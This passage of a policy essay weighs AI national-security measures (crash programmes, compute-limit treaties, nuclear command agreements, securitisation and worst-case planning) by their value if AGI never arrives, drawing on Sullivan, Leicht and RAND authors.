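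If AGI never comes, a crash programme to build it is the policy that most clearly fails. Sullivan and Feldman consider a new Manhattan Project, with extraordinary secrecy and perhaps new legal powers, only in World One. They don't think one would be needed even in World Two, where superintelligence is possible but China isn't racing. Some of the spending would still be useful without AGI, since a power station can supply factories as well as data centres, and research intended for AGI may improve ordinary models. But a government could buy power stations without the rest of the programme.

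A programme's goal matters more than its speed. Sullivan also calls for a mobilisation like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, but he wants it to produce batteries and drones and put robots and AI into factories. Such a programme could waste money, as any industrial policy can, but its value doesn't depend on AGI.

Whether a restraint agreement makes sense without AGI also depends on what it restrains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on how much computation developers may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used, and governments would ban research that led toward superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't exist. If superintelligence is impossible, the treaty would block some useful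 models without preventing a catastrophe.

Narrower agreements can be worthwhile with today's AI. In Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan recalls that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Getting China to accept this took nearly a year. He also warns that AI capability is much harder to count than warheads. But a faulty system could already misread a radar signal, and reducing that danger would be useful even if AI never improved.

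### The costs of treating AI as a security matter

So far, C has stood for the downside of a single policy. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes a wider downside. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. He was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI.

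Leicht's most persuasive objection concerns secrecy. If an agency says that only people with clearances know what the models can do, outside experts can't contradict it and voters can't judge its choices. Some secrecy is justified, as when US agencies withheld the names of the cryptographic systems in which AI had found weaknesses.

He also thinks securitisation is very hard to reverse, because information stays classified, contractors become entrenched and the Pentagon defends its budgets. Securitisation could weaken competition among American companies and discourage private investors, who have paid for most of the country's lead. Other countries might get less access to AI, and some might consider fighting before America's lead grew too large. A contest between armed forces could also put more pressure on developers to cut corners on safety than competition between companies does.

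According to Leicht, many of the people who predict securitisation could gain from it. Established AI companies could use secret government work to keep out newcomers, defence suppliers could win contracts, and safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a weapon than a commercial product. If enough of them call securitisation inevitable, others will start preparing for it and help bring it about.

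One of his supporting points from 2025, that progress on general-purpose models had little military value compared with its economic value, looks weaker now. Since then Mythos has shown what such models can do in cyber operations, and American forces have reportedly used Claude through Maven in a war.

Power could also become concentrated if governments left AI to the market. Segal warns that the leading companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power during a dispute over taxes. But he also describes the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. He wants a predictable balance between companies and the state, which he says doesn't yet exist.

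These costs can change the answer for a policy that seemed worthwhile even without AGI. Suppose a measure costs 10 and is worth 12 without AGI, but running it in secret adds 5 to the cost. It would then cost more than it is worth without AGI, and with A at 100 it would be justified only if the probability of AGI were above 3/88, or about 3.4 percent. The costs depend heavily on who runs the policy. A civilian agency can pay volunteers to repair open-source software and publish the results with almost none of the costs Leicht lists, while a secret state laboratory would probably incur all of them.

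Matan Chorev and Joel Predd answer this sort of caution in RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* by arguing that leaders rarely choose which problems they face. The attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions in Arab countries drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the worst form those forces might take. Chorev and Predd want them to plan for severe disruption from AI whether they are "bullish or bearish" about the technology. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian think tank's workshop, similarly urges governments to prepare for everything up to AGI or superintelligence within five years.

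Chorev and Predd's examples are all crises that happened. A fair test of worst-case planning would also count the crises that governments prepared for but that never came, and the cost of preparing for them. But Chorev and Predd mainly ask for plans and practical preparation, and writing a plan takes few resources compared with carrying out the policies it describes. A few dozen officials could work out how the government would respond if a company announced AGI, who would check the claim and which laws would apply. If AGI never came, the government would have lost some of those officials' time.

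Leicht's warning still applies to how officials plan. A plan that begins by putting the laboratories under military control would alarm rivals if it leaked, and would give some companies a reason to lobby for the crisis it describes. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing most of the plan, letting civilian agencies lead, and stating in advance what evidence would justify the emergency powers and when they would expire.
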